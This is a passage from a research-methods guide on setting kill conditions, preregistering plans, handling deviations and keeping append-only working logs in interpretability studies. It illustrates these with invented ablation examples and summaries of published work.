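AI agents can also run many analyses cheaply, but *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that explicit encouragement in the prompt can substantially steer their conclusions. It recommends publishing the exact prompts along with the code and data.

The report should include the counts and identify the choices behind any disagreement. With invented results for the grid of 36, it might read:

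> The circuit lay mainly in the late layers in 29 of 36 analyses. All seven exceptions were among the 12 analyses that used zero ablation. The other 24 used mean ablation or activations from another prompt.

The modal share is 29/36, or 0.81, which just passes at the loosest tolerance, but the pattern of exceptions is more useful than the fact that it passes. Zero ablation also removes information that is the same for every prompt, so the seven exceptions may come from testing a different question. The researcher could limit the claim to the other two ablations and test this narrower claim on new prompts, while still reporting all 36 results.

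## Deciding in advance which result would end the claim

Before testing a narrowed claim on new prompts, the researcher has to set a kill condition, which is a result that would oblige them to give up the claim. Without one, if removing an attention head lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 84%, someone who believes the head matters can call this a clear effect, and a sceptic can call it a minor one.

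### The parts of a kill condition

A kill condition specifies a quantity, a comparison, a threshold, a sample and a consequence. In an invented example, a researcher thinks that one head tells a model whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, so that the model can choose between "is" and "are". The intact model chooses correctly 95% of the time. The condition might read:

> We will replace the head's output with its average and measure how often the model prefers the correct verb on 400 new prompts. If the 95% confidence interval for this accuracy lies entirely above 80%, we will withdraw the claim that the model relies on this head for agreement.

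The quantity is the accuracy after ablation, the comparison is "entirely above", the threshold is 80%, the sample is the 400 prompts, and the consequence is withdrawal. The consequence is easy to leave out, but without it a researcher can report the failed prediction in the results and still keep the claim in the abstract.

The researcher needs a reason for the threshold. For example, they might have ablated 20 other heads in a pilot on different prompts and found that accuracy never fell below 83%. Accuracy below 80% would then mean more damage than removing a head usually causes.

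Choosing the right quantity can be harder. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the formation of one kind of attention head gives advance warning that a small transformer will learn to continue repeated sequences. Howe planned to judge the warning only by how well it predicted the order in which training runs would gain the ability. A simple rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well (both correlations were 0.977), so Howe's prediction that the head would do better failed. But the loss rule gave a median warning of only 50 training steps, while the head gave 975. Howe reported the failure and concluded that the plan had used the wrong measure.

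### Pass, kill, inconclusive and void

An acceptance condition is a result, fixed before the run, that entitles the researcher to assert the claim. In the example, the claim passes if the whole interval lies below 80%. If the interval includes 80%, the result is inconclusive. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The same accuracy can lead to different outcomes depending on the number of prompts.

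| Observed accuracy | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 65.4% to 82.6%: inconclusive | 69.7% to 78.3%: pass | 72.1% to 75.9%: pass |
| 78% | 69.9% to 86.1%: inconclusive | 73.9% to 82.1%: inconclusive | 76.2% to 79.8%: pass |
| 84% | 76.8% to 91.2%: inconclusive | 80.4% to 87.6%: kill | 82.4% to 85.6%: kill |

The claim passes if the model answers 303 or fewer of the 400 prompts correctly, and fails if it answers 335 or more correctly. The formula treats the prompts as independent, so 400 prompts built from two templates contain less information than the table indicates.

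The researcher also has to fix the number of prompts in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts until the interval clears 80% has many chances to pass by luck. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage caused by AI agents, had set a minimum of eight pairs for one of its confirmatory results but obtained only five. The researchers decided that adding weak models to reach eight would defeat the purpose of the minimum, so they presented the figure as descriptive only.

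A test is void when a control or the measurement fails. Running more prompts will only repeat the fault, whereas it may help if the test is inconclusive, meaning that the measurement worked but could not decide the question. The agreement test could count as void if the intact model gets less than 90% right on the new prompts, or if ablating a head already known to matter for agreement has no effect. The researcher checks both conditions before looking at the result for the head in question.

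### A template for researchers working alone

*Pre-Registration for Solo ML Researchers*, published in April 2026, offers a template for people who have no colleagues to ask why they changed metrics halfway through. Its example concerns compressing models, not interpreting them, but the structure carries over. The claim is that compression tailored to each task produces at least 15% less error than one general-purpose compression. It passes only if three things happen:

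- The error is less than 0.85 times that of the general-purpose version.
- The "trap cells" come out as expected.
- The method beats a random-chance score by more than 10%.

The random-chance score is a null baseline, the best score from ten runs in which the researcher replaces the learned directions with random ones. Trap cells are conditions whose outcome the researcher knows in advance. Random directions should do much worse than learned ones, and directions learned from computer code should do badly on mathematics. An uncompressed model should score almost perfectly, and if it doesn't, the measurement is broken.

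The claim fails if the tailored method does worse than the general one, either overall or in any single combination of layer and weight type. The researcher can then test the claim again only after writing and locking a new plan.

The template is less clear about void results. It tells researchers to record "inconclusive" when the traps misfire, but it also lists a failed test of the uncompressed model among its kill criteria. That failure should void the result instead.

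The rule about single combinations is also harsh. The example has 12 combinations, from four layers and three weight types. Suppose the method really works, but noise gives each combination an independent 5% chance of looking worse than the general version. The chance that at least one looks worse is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, so the rule would reject a true claim almost half the time. A researcher could avoid this by rejecting the claim only if a combination's whole interval lies on the wrong side, after correcting for the 12 tests.

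### Deriving a prediction from a mechanism

A researcher has to work out what a claim predicts in order to choose a kill condition. For circuits, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) derived three criteria, turned them into statistical tests, and applied the tests to six published circuits. The criteria are that a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, that the behaviour should be localized in the circuit, and that the circuit should contain nothing unnecessary.

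Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives a general procedure. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of simple steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The diagram then determines which activations the researcher should be able to swap without changing the model's behaviour.

In one of Redwood's illustrations, the model receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether either answer was yes, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the researcher can, under the hypothesis, replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works back from the output and makes all the permitted kinds of swap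 at once, using randomly chosen replacement inputs. If the hypothesis is right, average performance should stay the same.

Redwood tested this on a small transformer that judges whether strings of parentheses are balanced. The hypothesis was that the model relies on three attention heads, two to check that the string opens correctly and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and one to check that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Results were scored on a scale where 100% is the intact model's loss (its average error) and 0% is the loss with shuffled answers. Versions of the hypothesis that specified how one of the two checks works recovered 88% and 84%, and the version that specified both recovered 72%. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they are easier to refute.

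Redwood also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current token last time. A simple version of the account recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads compare three tokens instead of one, and made two other changes, after which it recovered 86%. The first result is good evidence against the simple version, but the second is weaker evidence for the revised one because the researchers made the changes to raise the score.

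Causal scrubbing gives a prediction but no threshold. Under a literal reading, any score below 100% refutes the hypothesis, yet Redwood Research accepted imperfect scores in practice and called this an inconsistency. The percentages are also hard to interpret without a baseline. About 26% of the parenthesis strings were balanced. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a 26% probability would have a loss of 0.573, compared with 4.30 for shuffled answers. It would therefore score about 87%, well above the 72% for the full hypothesis. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the scrubbed model stays very confident and its errors therefore add a lot to its loss. It still got 82% of the strings right, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. But if a researcher had chosen "at least 70% recovered" as the pass mark, a constant guess would have passed.

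False hypotheses can also pass. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tested the method on small artificial computations whose workings the researchers knew. In one task, causal scrubbing ranked wrong hypotheses sensibly. In others, it accepted false ones because the swaps improved performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged. Measuring the change on each input, or looking for the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows, would catch many such cases. In a comment on that work, one of the developers of causal scrubbing regretted presenting it as a test of hypotheses and now prefers to say that it reveals a strong prediction, which researchers can then compare with the truth.

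Few researchers have adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, suspects this is partly because it makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. Other researchers replied that it has worked reasonably well on very small models. Shlegeris also says its negative results helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability.

### Predictions that failed

One researcher trained small transformers on seven kinds of data, including board games and flight records, to find out what a model keeps in its residual stream. The hypothesis was that a probe can recover a feature if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. A model tracing a path through a maze needs its current position and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that a probe for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 more accurate on the trained model than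 on an untrained one. The difference was 0.152 (0.20 compared with 0.05), so the prediction failed.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow that attention might carry information from particular input positions forward whether or not the model needs it. Features the model would have to compute should still be absent unless they are useful. This led to two predictions about a new model trained on web-server logs. The size category of the first request in a session should be recoverable, and it was, with an advantage of 0.168. A running count of large responses should not be recoverable, because the model would have to compute it and had no need for it. The probe's advantage was 0.29, so this prediction failed too.

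The narrower idea that attention carries some inputs forward survived, but with little support, and the researcher gave it only a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. Without the thresholds, the researcher could easily have described 0.152 as a weak trace and kept the original hypothesis.

*Adversarial Passes That Killed Claims* reports a result opposite to the prediction. The claim was that training a model on human preferences changes its weights mainly in directions that the original model uses little. The rule required the share of the change in those directions to be at least 15% higher than after ordinary language training, in at least 80% of layers. In the paper's examples from two models, the share was lower (0.22 compared with 0.31, and 0.19 compared with 0.28). The paper calls only reversals like this one "falsified". That is too lenient, because a precise measurement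 of a 2% increase would also refute a claim of at least 15%.

### Thresholds that test nothing

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* set four thresholds for an explanation of a tiny transformer that tracks nested brackets. The model's output probabilities had to differ from the explanation's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure, and its weights had to match closely. The explanation also had to predict the effects of patching and ablation with correlations above 0.99. The difference in output probabilities was 0.000174, which exceeded the first threshold, and the paper reports a near-miss instead of loosening the requirement.

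The other three tests passed, but they could not have failed. The explanation consisted of the trained model's own weights with labels attached, so its weights matched the model's exactly. The predicted effects of interventions were mathematically guaranteed to match the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors. The paper acknowledges this and treats only the first test as substantive. But that test compared the model's outputs with the correct answers, so it measured how well the model did the task, not whether the labels correctly described how the model did it.

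The thresholds became real tests when the paper applied the explanation to four more copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. Three copies met the first threshold, but all four failed the rest. The weights differed by at least 0.26, against a limit of 0.001, and the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69.

These failures suggested a new hypothesis, that the copies represent the same information in rotated coordinates. The paper tested this on nine separately trained Pythia models. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations badly, in most layers worse than a constant guess. After a rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. But allowing for rotation did not bring the small models' weights anywhere near the limit, so the old claim still failed.

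A threshold can also be too strict for a reason unrelated to the claim. In *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) studied how the order of training data affects a model when the data contain two correct but conflicting ways of writing answers. Chen predicted that a group of results from a second model would span no more than two units of measurement noise, but they spanned 2.85. The first model's results, which Chen already had, spanned 2.18, so checking the limit against them would have shown that it was too strict.

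In another of Chen's experiments, the result was void if two groups of models differed in overall ability by more than one noise unit, and they differed by 1.33. Given the variation Chen reports across three training runs, two groups with no real difference would have met this requirement about six times in ten. Chen therefore overstates the problem in concluding that ability varied too much between runs for any outcome to meet it. The check is still a poor one because it would throw out about four in ten fair comparisons, and Chen could have found this with a short calculation beforehand.

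### Blaming something other than the claim

A researcher can always try to save a claim by blaming a failed prediction on something else. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as that the code works and the prompts are suitable. If a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but logic alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

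In the agreement example, someone could blame an accuracy of 84% on backup heads. This explanation is sometimes correct, as it would have been for the Name Movers in the IOI circuit.

Researchers can list the important assumptions beforehand and attach a check to each. If a check fails, the result is void, and if it passes, the researcher can't later blame that assumption for a failed prediction. An excuse that was not on the list counts as a new claim and needs its own test. For example, if backup heads explain the 84% accuracy, removing them together with the original head should bring accuracy below 80%, while removing only the backups should have little effect.

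The researcher who studied web-server logs tested an excuse in this way. The running count of large responses tends to rise through a session, so the probe might have been detecting position in the session instead of the count, which would have saved the hypothesis. But when the researcher controlled for position, the probe's advantage fell only from 0.29 to 0.22, so the prediction still failed.

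Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, adopted "anti-rescue" rules that prohibit changing thresholds after seeing the data, adding training runs to improve a result, or replicating more than once. The claim was that training with labels causes a network to sort its internal slots by type of evidence. Control networks, trained without those labels, were supposed to show no such sorting (a score between −2 and 2), but one scored 2.38, which suspended the claim.

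Checks on untrained networks and shuffled labels gave the expected results, so the measurement worked and the control network really was sorting a little. Xun then changed the question to whether labelled training produced more sorting than each control, and required a score of at least 3 in all six comparisons. Five passed and one scored 2.68, so the claim failed again. The rules allowed one larger replication, with new networks and 1,280 test questions instead of 320, and all six comparisons passed.

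This is much better than quietly accepting 2.68, although Xun changed the question after seeing the first data. In the replication, one of the three comparisons with an extra control, which Xun had excluded from the decision in advance, scored only 2.21. The claim passed under its own rules, but the size of the effect depends on the control.

*Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026) audited 25 modules of an AI agent, and some worked only after the auditors had fixed them. The audit did not count these successes in the agent's favour, because its criteria applied to the system as released.

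Researchers can use rules for voiding results to avoid unfavorable ones. One of Chen's controls threatened a main conclusion but was void because the two groups of models had learned different amounts. Chen published the figure anyway, declined to interpret it, and noted that, if valid, it would have required a change to the paper's abstract. A newly designed control then did require a change to the abstract. Publishing void results lets readers see whether they are mostly unfavorable.

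None of this solves the logical problem, because nobody can list every assumption and controls depend on assumptions too. A positive control on one head shows the ablation code works for that head, but the researcher still has to assume it works for the next. However, a researcher who has named and checked the likely excuses in advance will have few left when the prediction fails.

### The cost of killing a true claim

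A weak test can lead a researcher to reject a true claim. Suppose that ablating the agreement head reduces accuracy to 78%, so the claim is correct. With 400 prompts, the claim has about a 15% chance of passing, an 84% chance of an inconclusive result and a 0.3% chance of being rejected. If the researcher treated every result short of a pass as grounds for rejection, they would reject this true claim about 85% of the time.

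Requiring many passes at once has a similar effect. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which studied how language models turn written theories into code, required all 108 evaluations to pass. Even if each had an independent 99% chance of passing, all 108 would pass only about a third of the time. In this study 89 failed, so a more forgiving rule would probably have given the same verdict. When the result is closer, the researcher should report "not supported" and reserve "refuted" for evidence against the claim.

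Inconclusive results are also a problem, because a researcher can keep defending a doubtful claim by running one small test after another. A reasonable plan allows a single larger follow-up of a stated size and requires the researcher to withdraw the claim if that is inconclusive too. The second attempt slightly increases the risk of a false pass. If the true accuracy is exactly 80%, each attempt has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance of passing in two attempts is at most about 5%.

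## Registering the plan before the run, and what registration proves

A kill condition persuades readers only if they can tell the researcher wrote it before seeing the result. Preregistration means depositing the hypotheses, analyses and decision rules, with a date others can check, before seeing the data. It lets readers compare the plan with what the paper reports. It doesn't show that the plan was sensible, or that the researcher had no idea how the run would turn out.

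### What the plan has to fix

A plan is specific enough if a stranger could run it and reach the same verdict. For the invented claim that one attention head tells a model whether a subject is singular or plural, the entries might be:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights file, numerical precision and software versions |
| Data | 400 new prompts from a named script, none of them used in the pilot |
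| Components searched | All 144 heads in the pilot, and only the one chosen head in the deciding run |
| Intervention and metric | Replace the head's output with its average over the pilot prompts, and count how often the correct verb has the higher logit |
| Exclusions | Drop a prompt only if either verb is longer than one token, and replace it before the run |
| Decision rule | The results that count as pass, kill, inconclusive and void |
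| Deviations | Record the date and reason for each change and whether the result was already known, and report the planned analysis as well |

Small gaps in a plan can change the verdict. In this example, 335 correct answers out of 400 are just enough to refute the claim. Suppose the plan didn't mention exclusions. The researcher could look at the results, decide that three of the prompts the model got right were badly worded, and drop them. The 95% interval would then extend just below 80%, and the result would become inconclusive.

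The choice of metric can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, because few posts do, while a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first, as a success. A plan with two metrics has to specify which one decides the outcome, or commit the researcher to reporting both.

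Writing the plan as code makes it less ambiguous. *CONFIRM* (2026), a framework for AI agents that analyse brain scans, requires the agent to write a machine-readable plan before it fits any statistical model. Fixed scripts then calculate the results, and a separate stage determines whether the agent may report the claim as supported.

Researchers can run a pilot first, as long as the plan describes it and the run that decides the claim uses new data. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) argues that a pilot can predict how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need. Researchers could then register the claim together with the planned amount of testing, as they do for clinical trials.

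### Who controls the date

Some researchers date a plan by recording its hash, a short string calculated from the file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing one character of the plan produces a different hash. But the hash alone doesn't protect the plan, because anyone can calculate a new one for an edited file.

Suppose the plan requires accuracy to fall below 80% after ablation, but it falls only to 84% on 400 prompts, so the researcher should withdraw the claim. Instead, they change 80 to 90 in the plan, recalculate the hash, and enter it in their records under last week's date. The claim now passes, and an outsider who checks the plan against the hash will find that they match. The hash is evidence of the date only if somebody else received it before the run.

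Git, the program that most researchers use to track versions of their code, has the same weakness. Each saved version, called a commit, carries dates that Git normally takes from the user's computer, but the user can set them by hand. The owner of a tag, which is a label on a commit, can also move it. Each commit's identifier is a hash that depends on all the earlier commits, so rewriting an old plan changes every later identifier, but only someone who kept a copy of the original identifiers would notice. Hofman and colleagues suggest commits as a lightweight way to register a plan. This works if the researcher uploads the commit to a public site before the run and the site keeps its own record of when it arrived.

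| Method | Who controls the date | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in the researcher's own file | The researcher | The plan matches the hash |
| Tagged commit | The researcher, unless someone else recorded its arrival | The order of events as the researcher presents it |
| Public registry | The registry | This plan existed by that date |
| Timestamp from a trusted third party | The timestamping service | A file with this hash existed by that date |
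| Registered report | The journal | The plan existed, and reviewers accepted it before there were results |

The Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, two widely used registries, let researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to publish. A timestamping service needs only a hash of the plan, so it suits companies that can't show their plans to an outside registry. The researcher has to keep the original file, because nobody can recover a plan from its hash.

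In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. This gives the researcher less reason to hide a failure.

A researcher who registers plans privately could register 20, run them all, and reveal only the one that succeeded. If the claims are all false and each test has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Publishing each plan as soon as it is registered, or listing all of a project's plans in the paper, mostly prevents this. None of these methods shows that the researcher had not already run the experiment before registering the plan.

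### Proposals for machine learning

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, hosted workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021. They defined preregistration as "reviewing and accepting a paper before experiments are conducted". Other fields call this a registered report. Hofman and colleagues point out that registered reports are harder to organize than ordinary preregistration, because someone has to find qualified reviewers for each proposal.

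Their own proposal is a short form with two stages. Before training a model, the researcher records the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After choosing a final model but before testing it, they record its details and any changes to the earlier answers. They also state whether they have ever accessed the test data.

These stages would suit a circuit study well. The researcher would first register how they will search for components and which prompts they will use. After exploring freely, they would register the circuit they found and the test it must pass on prompts they had not yet used.

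To see how people use the form, Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students try to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. The researchers first showed the students data with shuffled outcomes, so they could examine each question without learning which ones predicted depression. Several students listed options instead of choosing one, and the researchers had to remind them to commit. One student registered a method for filling in missing answers and came to prefer another during model training, but kept to the plan.

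The researchers also asked what the students would do if the test score was disappointing. Half said they would go back to the test data to improve the model, which would make any later score on those data too optimistic. Each session lasted only 90 minutes and the study had no comparison group, so it shows where people struggle with the form but doesn't measure how much the form improves their results.

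Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes Predict-Intervene-Validate, a procedure for testing claims about model internals. The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it before anyone generates the test data, and checks it on networks that were not used to develop the claim. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism, with controls, and finally tests whether the claim holds under new conditions without retuning.

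Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of those flagged by the registered rule had the predicted property, and the rule flagged 92.0% of the networks that had it. The registered thresholds were strict enough to reject 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. Training hundreds of new networks is practical only when the networks are small, so a test on a large language model would usually have to use new prompts instead.

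### A registered multiverse

*Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale's multiverse analysis of the IOI task, shows how registration can work in an internals study. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and tagged the plan in a public repository before the main run. The paper is dated 12 August. Mahale also drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible direction of the result, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise.

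A trial run on six settings had shown that the rule for selecting circuits would discard far more analyses under some metrics than under others. Mahale disclosed this before locking the plan and then kept the rule. When one search method crashed, Mahale excluded it under criteria fixed beforehand instead of repairing it.

Mahale records deviations from the plan in a file that allows additions but no edits. Each entry includes the date and whether Mahale made the decision before or after seeing the affected result. The second detail is the most useful to a reader, because a researcher who hasn't seen a result can't change the analysis to improve it.

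Following a plan can also mean reporting a misleading number. One registered comparison met its threshold when Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, but missed it at six of the ten sizes. Mahale reported the pooled figure, as the plan required, and put the breakdown by size beside it to avoid misleading readers. The registered plan for the repeat on Pythia-160m includes criteria for replication and refutation.

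The date is the weak point because it rests on Mahale's own tag. To confirm it, an outsider would need the hosting site's record of when the plan arrived, or a copy that someone else made before the run.

### Evidence from psychology and medicine

Other sciences have used registration long enough to compare results with and without it. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

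This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of registering a plan. Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results, so negative findings are more likely to be published. Researchers may also choose the format for different kinds of studies, such as replications of findings they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider it plausible that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both, but their comparison can't separate the two effects.

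Registration without advance acceptance may make much less difference. In a comparison of 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, excluding registered reports, the average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. This makes real effects easier to detect, which could hide some reduction in false positives, but adjusting for sample size did not change the result.

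*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

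All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication. To register, researchers had to name their main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure. Without a declared main outcome, the researchers could have presented many of these trials as successes.

But registration and publication date coincide perfectly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the decline. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot conclude that registration caused the change.

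In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 12 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 1997, the year of the law that created the registry. Some of these trials had probably begun before anyone could register them, so registration before publication doesn't show that a trial was registered before its data were collected.

### Whether registration suits exploratory research

Much interpretability research is exploratory, and a researcher who doesn't yet know which attention heads matter can't register a prediction about them. A student in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried that the registration form would have ruled out an earlier project that produced important insights about transformers. The student then realized that the project was exploratory, so it hadn't needed registration.

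In most circuit discovery, too, only the confirming test needs registration. That test takes extra time and a fresh set of prompts, and researchers who can't run it can still publish their findings as candidates.

Exploration can also continue after registration. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) examines the internals of Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model. Its main set of interventions and its primary predictions were registered before the run. Two further experiments, including a comparison with a Pythia model, were added in dated amendments before they were run. The controls added during revision are labeled "post-hoc", so readers can weigh each result accordingly.

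### Secret pilots

A more serious problem for interpretability is that its experiments are quick to run. Nobody can secretly run a large heart trial before registering it, but ablating one head in a small model on 400 prompts may take less than a minute. A researcher could run the experiment, register a prediction that matches the result, and run it again, and even a date from a public registry would not reveal the first run.

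New prompts prevent part of the damage, because an effect found by luck will probably disappear on them. The researcher can prove that the prompts are new by making them depend on the outcome of a future public event. For example, the plan could include the script that generates the prompts and state that its random seed will be the winning numbers of a particular lottery draw after the registration date, so that nobody could have run exactly those prompts in advance. Predict-Intervene-Validate aims for the same protection by requiring registration before the test data exist.

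Even with a registered plan, a researcher who has secretly run a pilot can choose a safe threshold. Someone who already knows that accuracy will fall to about 74% can "predict" that it will fall below 80%. Readers should therefore ask why the researcher chose that threshold, as well as when. A threshold based on the effect of removing other heads is informative even if the researcher ran a pilot, because removing a head that passes lowers accuracy more than removing the comparison heads does.

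### Deviations from the plan

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, questions the purpose of registration itself. Popper measured the severity of a test by comparing how probable the evidence is with and without the hypothesis:

severity = p(evidence | hypothesis and background knowledge) / p(evidence | background knowledge)

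This formula doesn't depend on when the researcher thought of the hypothesis or how many other analyses they tried. On this view, deviating from the plan doesn't weaken a test, and a registered plan doesn't help readers judge how severe the test was. Popper did want researchers to agree on criteria of refutation beforehand, but Rubin points out that Popper regarded such agreements as provisional and open to revision.

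Registration has a clearer role under Mayo's account of severity, which depends on how often the whole procedure would pass a false claim. If a researcher plans three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that succeeds, the error rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and readers can see this from the registered plan. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has developed this case for registration, and *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on Mayo's blog, supports it.

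Rubin argues that even this benefit disappears if the researcher is free to deviate from the plan. Nobody knows how many other reasonable analyses the researcher might have switched to if the data had been different, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Research that Rubin cites found that 59% to 93% of preregistered psychology studies deviated from their plans at least once.

Popper's measure works well for some claims about internals. Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the right name would make GPT-2 small give the wrong answer. That result would be surprising without their account of the circuit, no matter when they wrote the prediction down.

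The measure works badly for searches. If a researcher tests 144 heads at the 5% level and reports one that passes, readers need to know about the other 143 tests. Rubin would answer that the claim concerns only that head, for which the error rate is still 5%. But the researcher chose the head because it passed, so readers can't infer from the 5% figure how often claims selected this way are false.

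Rubin's second argument is a good reason not to treat "preregistered" as a guarantee of a 5% error rate, but a weaker reason to ignore the plan, because readers can examine each deviation separately. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate from a Preregistration*, recommends judging a deviation by how it affects the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. If a script crashes before producing any output, repairing it can't favour the claim. Changing the metric after a failed prediction may well favour it, so readers also need to see the result on the original metric.

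Researchers can also plan for likely deviations, for example by registering which ablation they will use if the first one makes the model produce nonsense. Under the guide *Update your preregistration*, which covers the psychology registry PsychArchives, researchers can submit a new version of the plan before seeing the data. The new version gets its own date, and the old one stays on record. After seeing the data, they report any change as a deviation when they submit the paper.

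All of this depends on researchers disclosing their deviations, and *Best Laid Plans* (Willroth and Atherton, 2024) reports that most deviations in psychology are disclosed unsystematically or not at all. Readers can sometimes catch the omission. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes a psychology paper whose abstract called the study "pre-registered" although its statistical evidence came from analyses not in the plan. The paper didn't mention this, but outsiders could discover it because the plan was public.

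### Preprints that register themselves

Several preprints from 2026 call their predictions preregistered on the basis of files in their own repositories. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, is unusually clear about this. It defines "pre-registered" as written to a file before data collection, with the time and hash stored in the project's repository, and calls these "local records, not a third-party registry". It lists and dates the three items that met this definition and identifies later predictions that did not. Chen similarly gives the commits that fixed each threshold.

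A plan written before the run is useful even if nobody else can verify its date. A lot of bias comes from honest researchers who forget or reinterpret what they predicted, and a written plan protects them from this. It also gives readers exact thresholds to compare with the paper. However, a dishonest researcher could fake such a plan in a few minutes.

Self-registered failures deserve more trust than self-registered successes, because few researchers would invent a failed prediction. Chen, for example, reports that three registered mechanisms failed. But reporting failures doesn't prove when the successes in the same report were registered. Without an outside date, readers have only the researcher's word that the plan for a success came before the run.

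Researchers can get an independent timestamp with little extra work by depositing the same file in a public registry before the run or sending its hash to a timestamping service. Reviewers can reasonably ask for that timestamp. Without it, "planned in advance, according to the author" is more accurate than "preregistered".

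## Keeping a working log and making every number regenerate

Between registering a plan and publishing a paper, a researcher may do dozens of runs that nobody else ever sees. A working log is a dated, append-only record of runs, decisions and failures that the researcher keeps during the work. A regenerating artifact is a figure, table or number that a supplied script rebuilds from stored data. With both, a reader can trace a published number back to the run that produced it and see which other runs the researcher might have reported instead.

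### A discarded run that mattered

Each log entry needs a run identifier, the code version, the settings, the random seed, the outcome, and what the researcher decided to do with the result and why. The invented log below covers the earlier test of whether a model relies on one attention head to choose between "is" and "are". Every run uses 400 prompts, and the intact model is right 95% of the time.

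| Run | Code | Settings | Seed | Accuracy | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 May) | a41c | Template A | 1 | 74% | Keep |
| 2 (4 May) | a41c | Template B | 1 | 91% | Discard: the script may have ablated the wrong token |
| 3 (5 May) | a41c | Template A | 2 | 76% | Keep |
| 4 (5 May) | a41c | Template A | 3 | 75% | Keep, and draft the claim |
| 5 (9 May) | c09e | Template B, with the ablated token printed | 1 | 91% | Restore run 2: the token was right |

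A paper based on runs 1, 3 and 4 would report that removing the head lowers accuracy to about 75%. Readers would have no reason to think that the head hardly matters in template B. Suspecting a bug in run 2 was reasonable, but the researcher suspected one only in the run with the unwelcome result. Because the log gave a specific reason for discarding run 2, someone could check that reason five days later. The researcher now has to limit the claim to template A or find out what makes the templates differ.

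### Why nobody edits old entries

The entry for run 5 corrects the decision about run 2 but leaves the earlier line unchanged, so readers can still see that the researcher once blamed a bug. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of tools for economists who use AI, applies the same rule to claims. Its ledger records when a claim moves from open to verified or rejected, and why, and it keeps rejected claims with the counterexamples that disproved them.

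Software can enforce the rule. *Hard to Fool* (2026) describes an AI research system for finance in which each record contains the hash of the record before it. The system stops if anyone edits, removes or reorders a record. As with a hashed plan, someone who controls the whole file can still rewrite it or cut off the latest entries. Sending the newest hash to a timestamping service every week would protect all entries up to the latest timestamp.

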